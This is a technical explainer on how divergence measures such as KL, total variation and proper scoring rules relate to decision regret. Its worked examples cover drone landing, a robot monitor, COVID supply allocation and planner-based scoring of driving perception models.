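| Mean error | Claimed standard deviation | KL | Total variation | Excess CRPS | Aiming error if only the mean is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
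| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 4.50 | 0.87 | 0.19 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.13 m | 0.3 m |
| 0 m | 1.0 m | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.18 m | 0 m |

All three measures rank the second model highest, but a controller that uses only the mean does best with the third. A more cautious controller might not land when the predicted spread is 1 m, and the third model could be the least useful for that drone.

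For yes-or-no outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, coded as 1 or 0. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) uses it to compare ways of correcting probabilities under covariate and label shift. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², so it also combines noise with model error. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels per input are enough to estimate the noise term, whereas estimating entropy accurately takes more labels. With two classes, two labels are enough because independent labels for the same input disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the noise term.

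The Brier score and total variation are bounded, so they respond much less than KL does when a model neglects a rare event. If the true probability of a road is 0.20 and the model's estimate falls from 0.01 to zero, the Brier score's error term rises only from 0.036 to 0.040 and total variation from 0.19 to 0.20, while KL goes from 0.43 to infinity. Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, classify total variation as a metric, which gives the same distance in both directions, and KL as a divergence.

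### Monitoring a walking robot

A robot that predicts its own motion can soon observe how it actually moved. *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Marco, Morley and Tomlin, 2023) uses this to build a runtime monitor for a four-legged robot. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns a function from data and gives an uncertainty range for each prediction. Its training data came from ten minutes of the robot walking in circles on flat ground.

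At each step, the model predicts a distribution q over the robot's position and heading for the next three seconds. After a motion tracker measures the actual movement, the model's updated distribution over the same states serves as p, in place of the unknown truth. Although p comes partly from the model being tested, accurate measurements keep it close to what the robot did.

The team's measure is KL(q‖p), with the predicted states first. Their substitute for calculating it directly is the average squared distance between the measured path and 20 possible paths sampled from the model, scaled by the sensor noise. This score differs from the KL divergence by the log probability of the observations, which the team treats as constant although it changes as new observations arrive.

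The direction of the KL divergence affects how models rank. In the landing-pad example, KL(q‖p) is 4.5 nats for the model that predicts a spread of 0.1 m and 7.4 nats for the one that predicts 0.3 m, which reverses the earlier ranking. The average squared distance is also lower for the narrow prediction (0.11 m² versus 0.19 m²), because widely scattered samples lie farther from the measured position.

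After the runs, the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 across all conditions and flagged any step above 0.5. The monitor flagged 1.8% of steps in normal walking, 66.7% when a rope pulled on the robot, 64.4% on a route with rocky ground, and 79.0% when someone poked the robot with a pole. It shouldn't flag every step in the disturbed runs, since the rope was sometimes slack and the rocks covered only part of the route. The monitor flagged 87% of normal steps when it used a more standard Gaussian process trained on the same data, because that model predicted even familiar walking poorly. The score therefore reflects the model's errors as well as changes in the surroundings.

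### Estimating loss without labels

A vision model rarely gets such quick feedback, so researchers have tried to estimate its loss from unlabelled inputs. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) points out that this is impossible without some assumption, because unlabelled inputs contain no information about p(y | x). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this on loan data. It made the same changes to borrowers' features in two versions of the data, then flipped 2% to 20% of the loan-default labels in one of them. Every label-free signal gave identical readings for both versions in all ten time windows.

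The usual assumption is covariate shift, in which p(y | x) stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which reuses old labelled data but gives more weight to inputs that have become more common. If log loss is 0.2 on day images and 1.0 on night images, and night images go from 10% of the data to 50%, the estimated loss rises from 0.28 to 0.60. If the old data contain no night images, there is nothing to reweight. The estimate can also be wrong if p(y | x) changes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same labelled training data and unlabelled test data can be consistent with one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift, so no method can be right in both cases.

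Another estimate is the entropy of the model's own output distribution q, which equals the model's expected log loss if its probabilities are correct. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove that a separately trained loss predictor can improve on this estimate only by finding a group of inputs on which the model's probabilities are systematically wrong. They also prove that finding such a group makes a better loss predictor possible. Training a loss predictor requires labelled data.

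The model's own estimate is unreliable under shift because it assumes that q equals p, which would make KL zero. Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers are often confidently wrong on OOD data. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 1.54 on images like those in its training data and 16.2 on a different set of digits.

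We can estimate log loss correctly and still learn nothing about KL. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always answers 50%, whose loss is the same whatever the labels are. For the X-ray model, the entropy of q correctly gives a log loss of 0.69 nats for both groups of scans, but KL is zero for the ambiguous scans and 0.69 nats for the clear-cut ones.

*Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision for Fast-Calibration Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) replaces the model's confidence with its accuracy on earlier validation data and derives the resulting error. If accuracy has fallen since validation, the estimated log loss is too low. For example, if a two-class model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.90 and was right 90% of the time in validation, the estimated log loss is 0.33 nats. If its accuracy in service is 60%, the true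 log loss is 0.98 nats.

*Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010) estimated log loss to within 0.02 without test labels on a text-classification problem where the test topics differed from the training topics. But in its controlled tests, the estimates were more accurate when the classifier was more accurate, so the method may work worst when a shift has reduced the classifier's accuracy the most.

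*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) estimates squared error, which is equivalent to log loss for a normally distributed prediction with a fixed spread, and concludes that this estimate is a more reliable warning than novelty. On one unfamiliar type of radio channel, a novelty detector flagged 59% of the data even though the model's error stayed close to its usual level. When the equipment was moving at 60 km/h, error rose to 1.2 times the usual level with a weak signal and 2.7 times with a strong one. The difference is probably due to noise, which accounts for most of the error when the signal is weak and hides the model's contribution, much as entropy does in log loss.

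A few new labels help considerably. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's predictions as provisional labels and corrects their bias with a few true ones. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model that needs less compute to choose which inputs people should label. With up to 400 labels, this typically reduced the error in the estimated loss by 32% compared with choosing inputs at random.

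These methods estimate the loss, but computing KL also requires the entropy. *DEUP* (2021) trains one model to predict the loss at each input and subtracts a separate estimate of the noise. For log loss, the remainder estimates KL, but it is only as good as the noise estimate. For example, if a model's probabilities are exactly right in fog, its log loss of 0.67 nats there is all noise. Engineers who subtracted only the 0.06 nats of noise they had measured in clear weather would wrongly attribute about 0.6 nats to model error.

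## When does a small divergence guarantee a good decision?

Suppose engineers manage to estimate a model's KL divergence in fog, and it is small. To work out what that implies for landings, the operator has to relate the divergence to regret, which is the expected utility the system loses by acting on the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

Let u(a, y) be the utility of action a when the outcome is y, and let U_p(a) = Σ p(y) u(a, y) be its expected utility under the true distribution p. A system that trusts the model takes a_q, the action with the highest expected utility under q. Someone who knew p would take a*, the best action under p. The regret is

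R = U_p(a*) − U_p(a_q).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the model leads to an action that is best under the true probabilities. It is an average over outcomes, so a drone can make a decision with zero regret and still hit something through bad luck.

### A bound for every use

Suppose utility always lies in a range of width B. Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the regret into three parts:

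R = [U_p(a*) − U_q(a*)] + [U_q(a*) − U_q(a_q)] + [U_q(a_q) − U_p(a_q)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because a_q is the best action under q. Each of the other two compares the expected utility of a single action under p and under q. To limit that difference, let m be the midpoint of the utility range, so that u is never more than B/2 away from m. Subtracting m from every utility changes nothing, since p and q both sum to 1, and therefore

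|U_p(a) − U_q(a)| = |Σ (p(y) − q(y)) (u(a, y) − m)| ≤ (B/2) Σ |p(y) − q(y)| = B · TV,

where TV is the total variation between p and q. Two such brackets give R ≤ 2B · TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV ≤ √(KL/2) when KL is in nats. Putting the two together,

R ≤ 2B · TV ≤ B √(2 · KL).

The bound holds for any number of actions and for every utility function with range B, so an engineer can apply it before anyone has decided what the model is for. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds with either KL(p‖q) or KL(q‖p). Because the square root is concave, average regret over many inputs is at most B √(2 × average KL). The average must be taken over the inputs that the drone encounters in service, because a small KL on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret in fog.

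The bound is loose because it is so general. Halving the bound requires cutting KL to a quarter of its value. Regret can never exceed B anyway, so the bound is uninformative once KL reaches 0.5 nats. The three predictions of the landing pad's position had divergences between 1.15 and 4.50 nats, so the bound is uninformative for all of them.

### Land or abort

As an illustration, a drone above a single pad gets a utility of 1 for landing if the pad is clear, −9 for landing if it is obstructed, and 0 for aborting. If the pad is clear with probability p, landing has an expected utility of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. The true probability is 0.88, so the drone should abort. Model A assigns a probability of 0.92 to the pad being clear, and model B assigns 0.60.

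| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a clear pad | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| KL from the truth (nats) | 0.0095 | 0.19 |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Action | Land | Abort |
| True expected utility of that action | −0.20 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bound, B √(2 · KL) with B = 10 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

Model A's divergence is about one-twentieth of model B's, but model A leads to the wrong decision. Its regret of 0.20 is well within the bound of 1.4. Some of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality, since 2B · TV is only 0.8. Aborting is worth 0 whatever the probabilities are, so the model's error affects only the expected utility of landing. This halves the 0.8 to 0.4, which is the gap between the expected utility of landing under model A (0.20) and its true value (−0.20). Only the part of the gap below zero counts as regret, because aborting would have yielded 0.

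Model B shows that a good decision doesn't require a small KL. The drone correctly aborts on any prediction below 0.9, including predictions so close to zero that the KL is enormous. But a small enough KL does guarantee a good decision. On this pad, a model goes wrong only if it predicts 0.9 or higher, which requires a KL of at least 0.0021 nats. An engineer who knew only that B = 10 would need a KL below 0.0002 nats to rule out a regret of 0.20 using the general bound.

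These tolerances depend on how close the true probability is to the threshold. If it were 0.899, a far smaller error would change the decision, but the mistake would also reduce expected utility by only 0.01.

### KL as a sum over thresholds

Writing KL in terms of decisions shows why it favours model A so strongly. Many choices between acting and holding back have the same structure as the drone's, but with a different threshold c. Acting is worth 1 − c if things go well and −c if they don't, and holding back is worth 0. If things go well with probability p, acting has an expected utility of p − c, so it is the better choice when p is above c. (The drone's problem is the case c = 0.9, with all utilities multiplied by ten.) Relying on a model that predicts q leads to the wrong choice only if c lies between p and q, and the regret is then |p − c|.

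For a yes-or-no outcome, KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), and it is zero at q = p. Integrating from there gives

KL(p‖q) = ∫ from q to p of (p − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc.

The numerator is the regret at threshold c, with its sign arranged so that the integral is positive whichever of p and q is larger. KL is therefore the sum of the model's regrets over all thresholds, each with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). Model A errs only for thresholds between 0.88 and 0.92. That narrow band happens to include the drone's. Model B errs over the much wider band from 0.60 to 0.88, which accounts for its larger KL, but the drone's threshold is outside it. (For a drone that lost only 3 on an obstructed pad, the threshold would be 0.75 and model A would be the better one.)

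The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. KL refers to no particular use, but it is not neutral between uses, since it gives most weight to decisions that turn on near-certainty. The Brier score's error term has an integral of the same kind:

(p − q)² = ∫ from q to p of 2(p − c) dc.

The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. By this score, model B's error is 49 times model A's (0.0784 against 0.0016), while by KL it is 20 times. The gap is narrower under KL because model A's mistakes affect users with high thresholds. Both scores still put model A well ahead, and reversing that order would take a weight concentrated near 0.9.

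The integral also proves Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) is at least 4, so KL is at least 2(p − q)², where |p − q| is the total variation. The inequality also holds for more outcomes, because we can group them into those with higher probability under p than under q and all the rest. This grouping leaves total variation unchanged and can't increase KL.

### Proper scoring rules

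Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) traces the general idea to a 1971 paper by Leonard Savage. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores for yes-or-no events are weighted sums over decision thresholds, and the two integrals above are examples.

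In 2004, Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid worked in the other direction, starting from an arbitrary decision problem. They studied a generalised entropy, the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can reach when the outcome follows p. When the decision is to announce a probability, this is the ordinary entropy H(p) under log loss and p(1 − p) under the Brier score. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery's 2007 characterisation links the two approaches because each proper score corresponds to a concave function of p, its generalised entropy. The weight on a threshold c is the curvature of that function at c, which is 1/(c(1 − c)) for log loss and 2 for the Brier score.

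Any use with a stated utility also defines a proper score, which is the loss that results from taking the best action according to the forecast. No forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, because the best action under the true probabilities is by definition the one with the lowest expected loss. The score need not be strictly proper, since all forecasts that lead to the same action get the same score. For the drone, a forecast of 0.60 scores as well as the true probability of 0.88.

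A better generic score therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with an example. In a long series of events, half happen. One forecaster always gives 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, for a better score of 0.20. Suppose a user bets on or against each event. Betting that it will happen gains 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while betting against it gains 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. With the first forecaster, the user always bets on the event and earns 0.4 per round on average. With the second, the user earns only 0.3, because they lose 0.9 each time an event happens that the forecaster had ruled out.

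Log loss would have ruled out the second forecaster, whose loss is infinite because events given zero probability happened. But the problem returns if the forecaster gives 9% and 91% instead. The log loss is then 0.56 nats, better than the constant forecast's 0.69. The user's threshold is 10%, so the bets are the same as before and still earn 0.3. This is consistent with the regret bound, which limits how bad each model can be separately but does not determine which of two models is better for a given user.

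### Measures for a chosen set of decisions

Some measures fall between KL divergence and the utility of one particular drone, because they involve decisions but aren't tied to a single user. They differ in what they compare and in which users their guarantees cover.

H-divergence measures differences between two distributions, p and q, that matter for a given decision. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, define it through generalised entropy. One version is the lowest expected loss on an equal mixture of p and q, minus the average of the lowest expected losses on p and q separately. This divergence is zero if one action is best for both distributions, because choosing a single action for the mixture then adds no expected loss, and positive if they have no best action in common.

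In the land-or-abort problem, aborting is best under both the truth and model B, so the H-divergence between them is zero. The H-divergence between the truth and model A is 0.10. The lowest expected loss is 0 under the truth and −0.20 under model A, where landing has an expected gain. It is also 0 under the mixture of the two, where the probability of a clear pad is exactly 0.90. The average of the losses under the truth and model A is −0.10, which is 0.10 below the loss under the mixture.

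The method's designers mostly use it to compare pairs of datasets, treating an entire model or plan as the "action". In one example, they measure how much worse a single energy infrastructure would perform over a whole period than infrastructure that adapts to the changing climate. In another, they select the features most relevant to predicting income. Race entered the top five when they gave more weight to errors on high earners, and marital and relationship status entered when they gave more weight to errors on low earners.

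An operator could use H-divergence to check whether day and night differ in a way that matters for landing. A value of zero would mean that one landing rule is optimal in both, but this result would apply only to the landing task. It would not show that the drone's current model follows that rule, because H-divergence is calculated from the best available action for each dataset, and the current model may do badly on both. Zhao and Cao likewise argue in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy* that the importance of a difference between datasets can depend on the learning model.

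A measure designed for one decision can be misleading for another. Kittler and Zor (2016), in *Delta divergence*, wanted to detect when two classifiers disagree about an object, as a sign of a faulty sensor or an unusual scene. They found KL unsuitable, partly because it has no upper limit and partly because classes that neither classifier would choose add noise, or "clutter". Their alternative uses only the probabilities of the labels that the two classifiers prefer, plus the probability that both are wrong. Suppose that two models each give a landing spot a probability of 0.70 of being low vegetation. One puts 0.28 on tree and 0.02 on road, and the other does the reverse. KL between them is 0.69 nats, all of it from classes that neither model would choose. That difference is irrelevant to a user who needs only the top label, but it is the most important one for a drone that must avoid roads.

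### Guarantees for many users

Some developers supply a model to customers whose utilities they don't know. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, use the example of a service that predicts skin diseases for many hospitals, each with its own treatments and costs. Their requirement, decision calibration, applies to a set of loss functions. If a hospital follows any decision rule that would be optimal under some loss in the set, the average loss it calculates from the predictions must equal the average loss it actually suffers, whichever loss function in the set is used to measure both.

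Two guarantees follow for every hospital in the set. It knows its average loss in advance, which is useful because it never learns many patients' true diagnoses. It also can't reduce that loss by acting on the predictions as if it had another loss function from the set, for example by using a more cautious hospital's treatment threshold.

Familiar kinds of calibration protect particular groups of users. Confidence calibration, which requires the top label to be right 80% of the time when the model's confidence is 80%, is enough for someone who either reports the top label or answers "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. Protecting every possible user requires the classes to occur with exactly the predicted probabilities among all inputs to which the model assigns the same full set of probabilities. The data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of classes. The compromise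 in the 2021 paper is to protect everyone who chooses among at most K actions, whatever their losses. The number of labelled examples needed then grows only polynomially with K and the number of classes.

The team tested this on skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses, using a classifier with about 90% accuracy. They drew 500 random loss functions with three actions each and compared predicted with actual losses. In their example of a hospital deciding whether to treat, actual losses were generally much higher than predicted before recalibration, which almost eliminated the gap. Across the random loss functions, recalibration reduced both the average and the worst gap, but the decisions improved only slightly. The method also helped on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but less so with all 1,000 classes. The inner step of the procedure is hard to compute exactly, and *On Computationally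 Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general.

"No regret" here is weaker than zero regret against the true probabilities. For example, the X-ray model's 50% predictions for the clear-cut scans are decision calibrated because half of those patients do need casts. The hospital can't improve its decisions by reinterpreting the 50%, but a doctor who looked at the scans would make far better ones. KL divergence does reflect this shortfall. The guarantee is also an average over the population that supplied the labelled examples, so recalibrating a drone's model on clear days doesn't guarantee good decisions in fog.

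Kleinberg and colleagues do not assume a fixed population, and they allow an adversary to choose the sequence of outcomes. Each day, a forecaster gives a probability for a yes-or-no event and then learns whether it happened. The baseline is a constant forecast equal to the event's overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret that any user with utilities between −1 and 1 can have from following the forecasts instead of this baseline. If the error grows more slowly than the number of days T, every such user eventually does at least as well per day, on average, as with the baseline.

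For yes-or-no events, checking all users reduces to checking thresholds. Any bounded proper score is a weighted sum of V-shaped scores, each of which corresponds to one threshold. The worst regret among the V-shaped scores is at least half the worst regret overall. The team also gives a randomised algorithm whose expected error grows only in proportion to √T. No algorithm can guarantee that rate for ordinary calibration error, which in the worst case grows at least as fast as T to the power 0.528.

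The reduction fails when there are several outcomes. Forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error. With four or more outcomes, no family of scores described by finitely many parameters can serve the same purpose as the V-shaped scores.

U-calibration compares forecasts against a weak benchmark, a constant forecast that ignores the day's conditions. A user might also want to know whether they should have aborted every time they landed. The loss from failing to make the best such replacement is called swap regret, and *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) notes that U-calibration does not guarantee low swap regret. The paper's method achieves this for all users without full calibration, by making forecasts that are unbiased on a carefully chosen collection of events. These online methods all depend on regular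 feedback. A walking robot gets it within seconds, but a drone that aborts may never get feedback on whether the pad was clear.

### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

So far each decision has depended on a single outcome. Suppose instead that a drone can fly to a second pad if the first is obstructed. Landing on either pad is worth 1, and finding both obstructed is worth −19. Setting off is worthwhile if the chance that both are obstructed is below 5%.

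Each pad is obstructed with probability 0.10, and the model predicts exactly that for each. If the planner treats the pads as independent, it calculates a 1% chance that both are obstructed and an expected utility of 0.80 for setting off. But the pads are next to each other, and whatever obstructs one always obstructs the other. The true chance is therefore 10%, and the expected utility of setting off is −1. Staying put has a utility of 0, so the regret is 1 even though the KL for each pad is zero.

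The regret bound still holds if the KL divergence covers every outcome the decision depends on. The true joint distribution gives probability 0.90 to both pads being clear and 0.10 to both being obstructed. The independent prediction gives these cases 0.81 and 0.01, and gives the remaining 0.18 to cases where only one pad is clear, which never happen. The KL divergence between the joint distributions is 0.33 nats. A test that scores each pad separately and adds up the log losses would not detect this divergence, because the prediction gives each pad the correct 0.90 probability of being clear.

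*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) argues that good decisions can require accurate joint predictions of several outcomes, rather than just accurate predictions for each outcome separately. It measures both kinds of prediction by KL, and its argument covers problems that involve choosing a combination of options, making predictions in sequence, or choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. For repeated choice, the paper also proves a regret bound showing that accurate joint predictions suffice for near-optimal results with a variant of Thompson sampling, a method that draws one plausible version of the world at random and acts as if it were true.

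Joint predictions matter in sequences because they determine what one observation reveals about the next. If a model gives every pad in a new district a 50% chance of being usable, that could mean about half are usable, or that either all or none are. In the second case, a drone should inspect one pad before planning anything else. Similarly, a detector's misses in the dark tend to come in runs, so a planner that treats them as independent will underestimate the chance of a long run.

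Regret as defined here also covers only one decision at a time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes problems in which each decision also determines what the decision-maker learns. For example, a doctor sees only the effect of the treatment given. Model B's drone has zero regret when it aborts over the pad, but if it aborts everywhere, its operators will collect no evidence that a forecast of 0.60 is too low.

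### Sharing out hospital supplies

The drone's utilities are invented, so the example doesn't show how often the choice of measure changes a ranking of real models. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) tested this on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. They note that forecasters in other fields have long distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happens, from its value to someone making a decision, and they mainly cite a 1993 paper by Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts. In the epidemic forecasting papers they reviewed, they found no explicit connection between how a forecast was scored and how anyone used it.

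They imagined an official dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the 50 states and Washington, DC, where each new admission needs one unit. The official uses a forecast made two weeks ahead and chooses the division with the lowest expected unmet need, which means giving every state the same forecast probability of having enough. The allocation score is the unmet need that the best division would have avoided, so zero is perfect. The best division is chosen using the actual admissions rather than their true probabilities, but this benchmark is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

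The total is a sum over states, so its expected value depends only on the separate forecast for each state, and joint predictions aren't needed. The score depends on relative need. For example, if the forecasts for two locations are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, the best division of 10 units is 2 and 8. Doubling both means leaves the division and the score unchanged, even though the original and doubled forecasts can't both be right about the overall level.

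For comparison, the team used the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS and was a standard measure for COVID-19 forecasts. This score is also based on a decision, in which a buyer for one location pays C for each unit and loses L for each unit of unmet need. The best purchase is the quantile of the forecast at probability 1 − C/L, and averaging the buyer's results over a range of costs gives the CRPS. The allocation score is instead based on deciding who gets a fixed supply.

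The data covered 15 weeks around the first Omicron wave, from November 2021 to the end of February 2022. The table shows six of the ten models that made forecasts for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, when there were 19,581 admissions. Lower scores are better, and ranks are out of all ten models.

| Model | Avoidable unmet need | Rank | Mean interval score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 1 | 133 | 4 |
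| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 2 | 159 | 5 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 3 | 91 | 1 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 8 | 102 | 2 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 9 | 129 | 3 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 10 | 213 | 10 |

Across all ten models, the two sets of ranks correlate at only about 0.33. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, but allocating by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low overall, which made its interval score much worse, but they better predicted which states would need more than others. An official who picked JHUAPL-Bucky for its interval score would have left 689 more units of need unmet than one who picked CU-select.

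The two rankings differed much less over a longer period. For the nine models with forecasts from each of 13 weeks, the average ranks on the two scores have a correlation of about 0.83. The same four models ranked highest on both scores. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns was first by the interval score but fourth by the allocation score, and the ensemble that combined many teams' forecasts rose from second to first. The interval score was therefore a reasonable guide to which models were generally useful for this decision, but a poor guide in the week when the shortage was close to its worst.

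The stakes also varied over the wave. In the first three weeks of December and the last three of February, the average avoidable need was below 100 units, because supply exceeded demand and almost any sensible division would have worked. The scores were highest when admissions were close to 15,000. Similarly, in the drone example, an error in the probability matters only if it moves the probability across the threshold.

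Scoring the decision also allowed a comparison with using no forecast. Dividing the supply in proportion to population left an average of 464 units of avoidable need over the 13 weeks. Only the ensemble did better, with 389. The interval score can't be used for this comparison because a population-based rule has no forecast to score.

The exercise was hypothetical, and the teams might have submitted different forecasts if they had known about the allocation score. They submitted 23 quantiles for each state, from which Gerding and colleagues had to reconstruct full distributions. The utility function is also a simplification. It treats a missing unit as equally harmful in every state, ignores fairness, and assumes that the allocation doesn't affect how many people fall ill. The last assumption is reasonable for ventilators, which go to people who are already sick, but not for vaccines, because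 acting on a good forecast could prevent some of the illnesses it predicted and so make it wrong.

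## How are perception and prediction models scored through a planner?

Gerding and colleagues could score forecasts by the decisions they led to because the official's utility was simple to write down. A self-driving car's detector affects outcomes less directly. It reports where nearby cars and people are, a second model may predict where they will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. Several research groups therefore use a planner to work out which errors matter.

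The usual scores leave out the planner. Average precision, the standard score for detectors, combines precision and recall, so a missed car counts the same whether it is parked far behind or braking just ahead. An overall average can also hide where a detector has improved. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), recall was 29% with 320-pixel images and 42% with 640-pixel images, but within 10 metres it was 65% with both, so the sharper images helped only with objects farther away.

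Prediction models have a similar problem. Their usual score is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted path and the actual path of the person or vehicle. Log loss has the same problem. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians who move independently, one ahead of the car and one behind it. The total log loss is the sum of the two losses, so a bad prediction for the pedestrian behind raises it as much as an equally bad one for the pedestrian ahead.

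### Planning KL-Divergence

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They called the score Planning KL-Divergence (PKL) and computed it on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 annotated driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

They first trained a neural network as the planner, using log loss on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. Its input is a top-down view of parts of the map and of the boxes around objects over the past two seconds. For each quarter-second step over about the next four seconds, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre square of ground. During training, the boxes in the input were always the true ones, which people had labelled.

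To score a detector, they run this planner twice on the same scene, once with the true boxes o* and once with the boxes A(s) that the detector produced from the sensor data s. They then compare the two distributions of the car's position x at each future step Δ and add up the results:

PKL = Σ KL( p(x at t+Δ | o*) ‖ p(x at t+Δ | A(s)) ).

The score for a whole dataset is the average over scenes. A perfect detector scores zero because the planner receives the same input both times. Adding the time steps together assumes the car's positions at different times are independent given the boxes. The derivation also assumes other road users do not react to the car during those few seconds.

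PKL accounts for downstream use by applying a generic divergence to two distributions over where the car will go. Both come from the planner, so PKL doesn't need the unobserved true probabilities that a classifier's KL requires. Anyone with labelled boxes can calculate it exactly, even for a detector that gives no probabilities.

A simplified example has a single future step and two possible plans, with illustrative probabilities:

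| Detector's error | Continue / stop, true boxes | Continue / stop, detector's boxes | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a parked car behind | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Reports a truck ahead that isn't there | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Misses a real truck ahead | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 1.36 |

Average precision would treat the two missed vehicles alike, while PKL is hundreds of times larger for the truck.

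Philion and colleagues checked that the real planner behaves this way. They compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a hand-designed score that gives half its weight to average precision and half to the accuracy of each matched box's position, size, heading and other properties. When they added random errors to the true boxes, both scores got worse. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS hardly depended on which five, but PKL was worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast, even though nobody had programmed distance or speed into it. A leading detector got its worst PKL in a scene where it reported a nonexistent vehicle directly in front of the car.

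They also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They used 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed, and 79% of the 730 answers agreed with PKL. The result applies only to such disagreements, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task. The answers also reflect what looks dangerous to people, which may differ from what causes crashes.

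PKL can rank two detectors in the opposite order from average precision. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) ran two detectors on ten nuScenes sequences. The detector with the higher average precision (0.45 against 0.32) had the worse mean PKL (79 against 4.1). Ceccarelli and Montecchi attribute this to the sizes, headings and speeds that the detectors reported, which affect the plan but not average precision.

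### When a different plan is just as safe

In the table above, the imaginary truck and the missed truck have similar divergences, although one leads to a needless stop and the other to a collision. PKL measures only how far the plan moves, regardless of the consequences. Ceccarelli and Montecchi make the same point about real detectors. When they kept every box that seemed to pose a danger, however unsure the detector was, they recovered a bus that the planner had been missing in one scene. Mean PKL still rose from 79 to 81, because the rule also kept many boxes for objects that did not exist.

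Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, describe cases where the size of the change in a car's path is misleading. A car may make a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, which only wastes time, or swerve slightly and hit a real one. Passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right can change the path considerably but make the drive no worse.

Their alternative, TIP, uses the planner's own utility function. Let p be the true distribution of the surroundings, q the one that the perception system reports, and a* the best action under p. As before, U_p(a) and U_q(a) are the expected utilities of action a under each. For every action the planner considers, they calculate how much the error reduces the lead of a* over that action:

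D(a) = [U_q(a*) − U_q(a)] − [U_p(a*) − U_p(a)].

TIP is the lowest value of D(a), so it is zero or negative.

In one of the paper's examples, a car 2 metres wide can drive on, which costs 10 if it hits a cone, or brake hard, which always costs 5. The cone is 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, but the detector places it 0 to 1 metre to the left. Driving on is actually better by 5, but braking would be better by 5 if the detector were right. TIP is therefore −10, while the regret from braking unnecessarily is 5.

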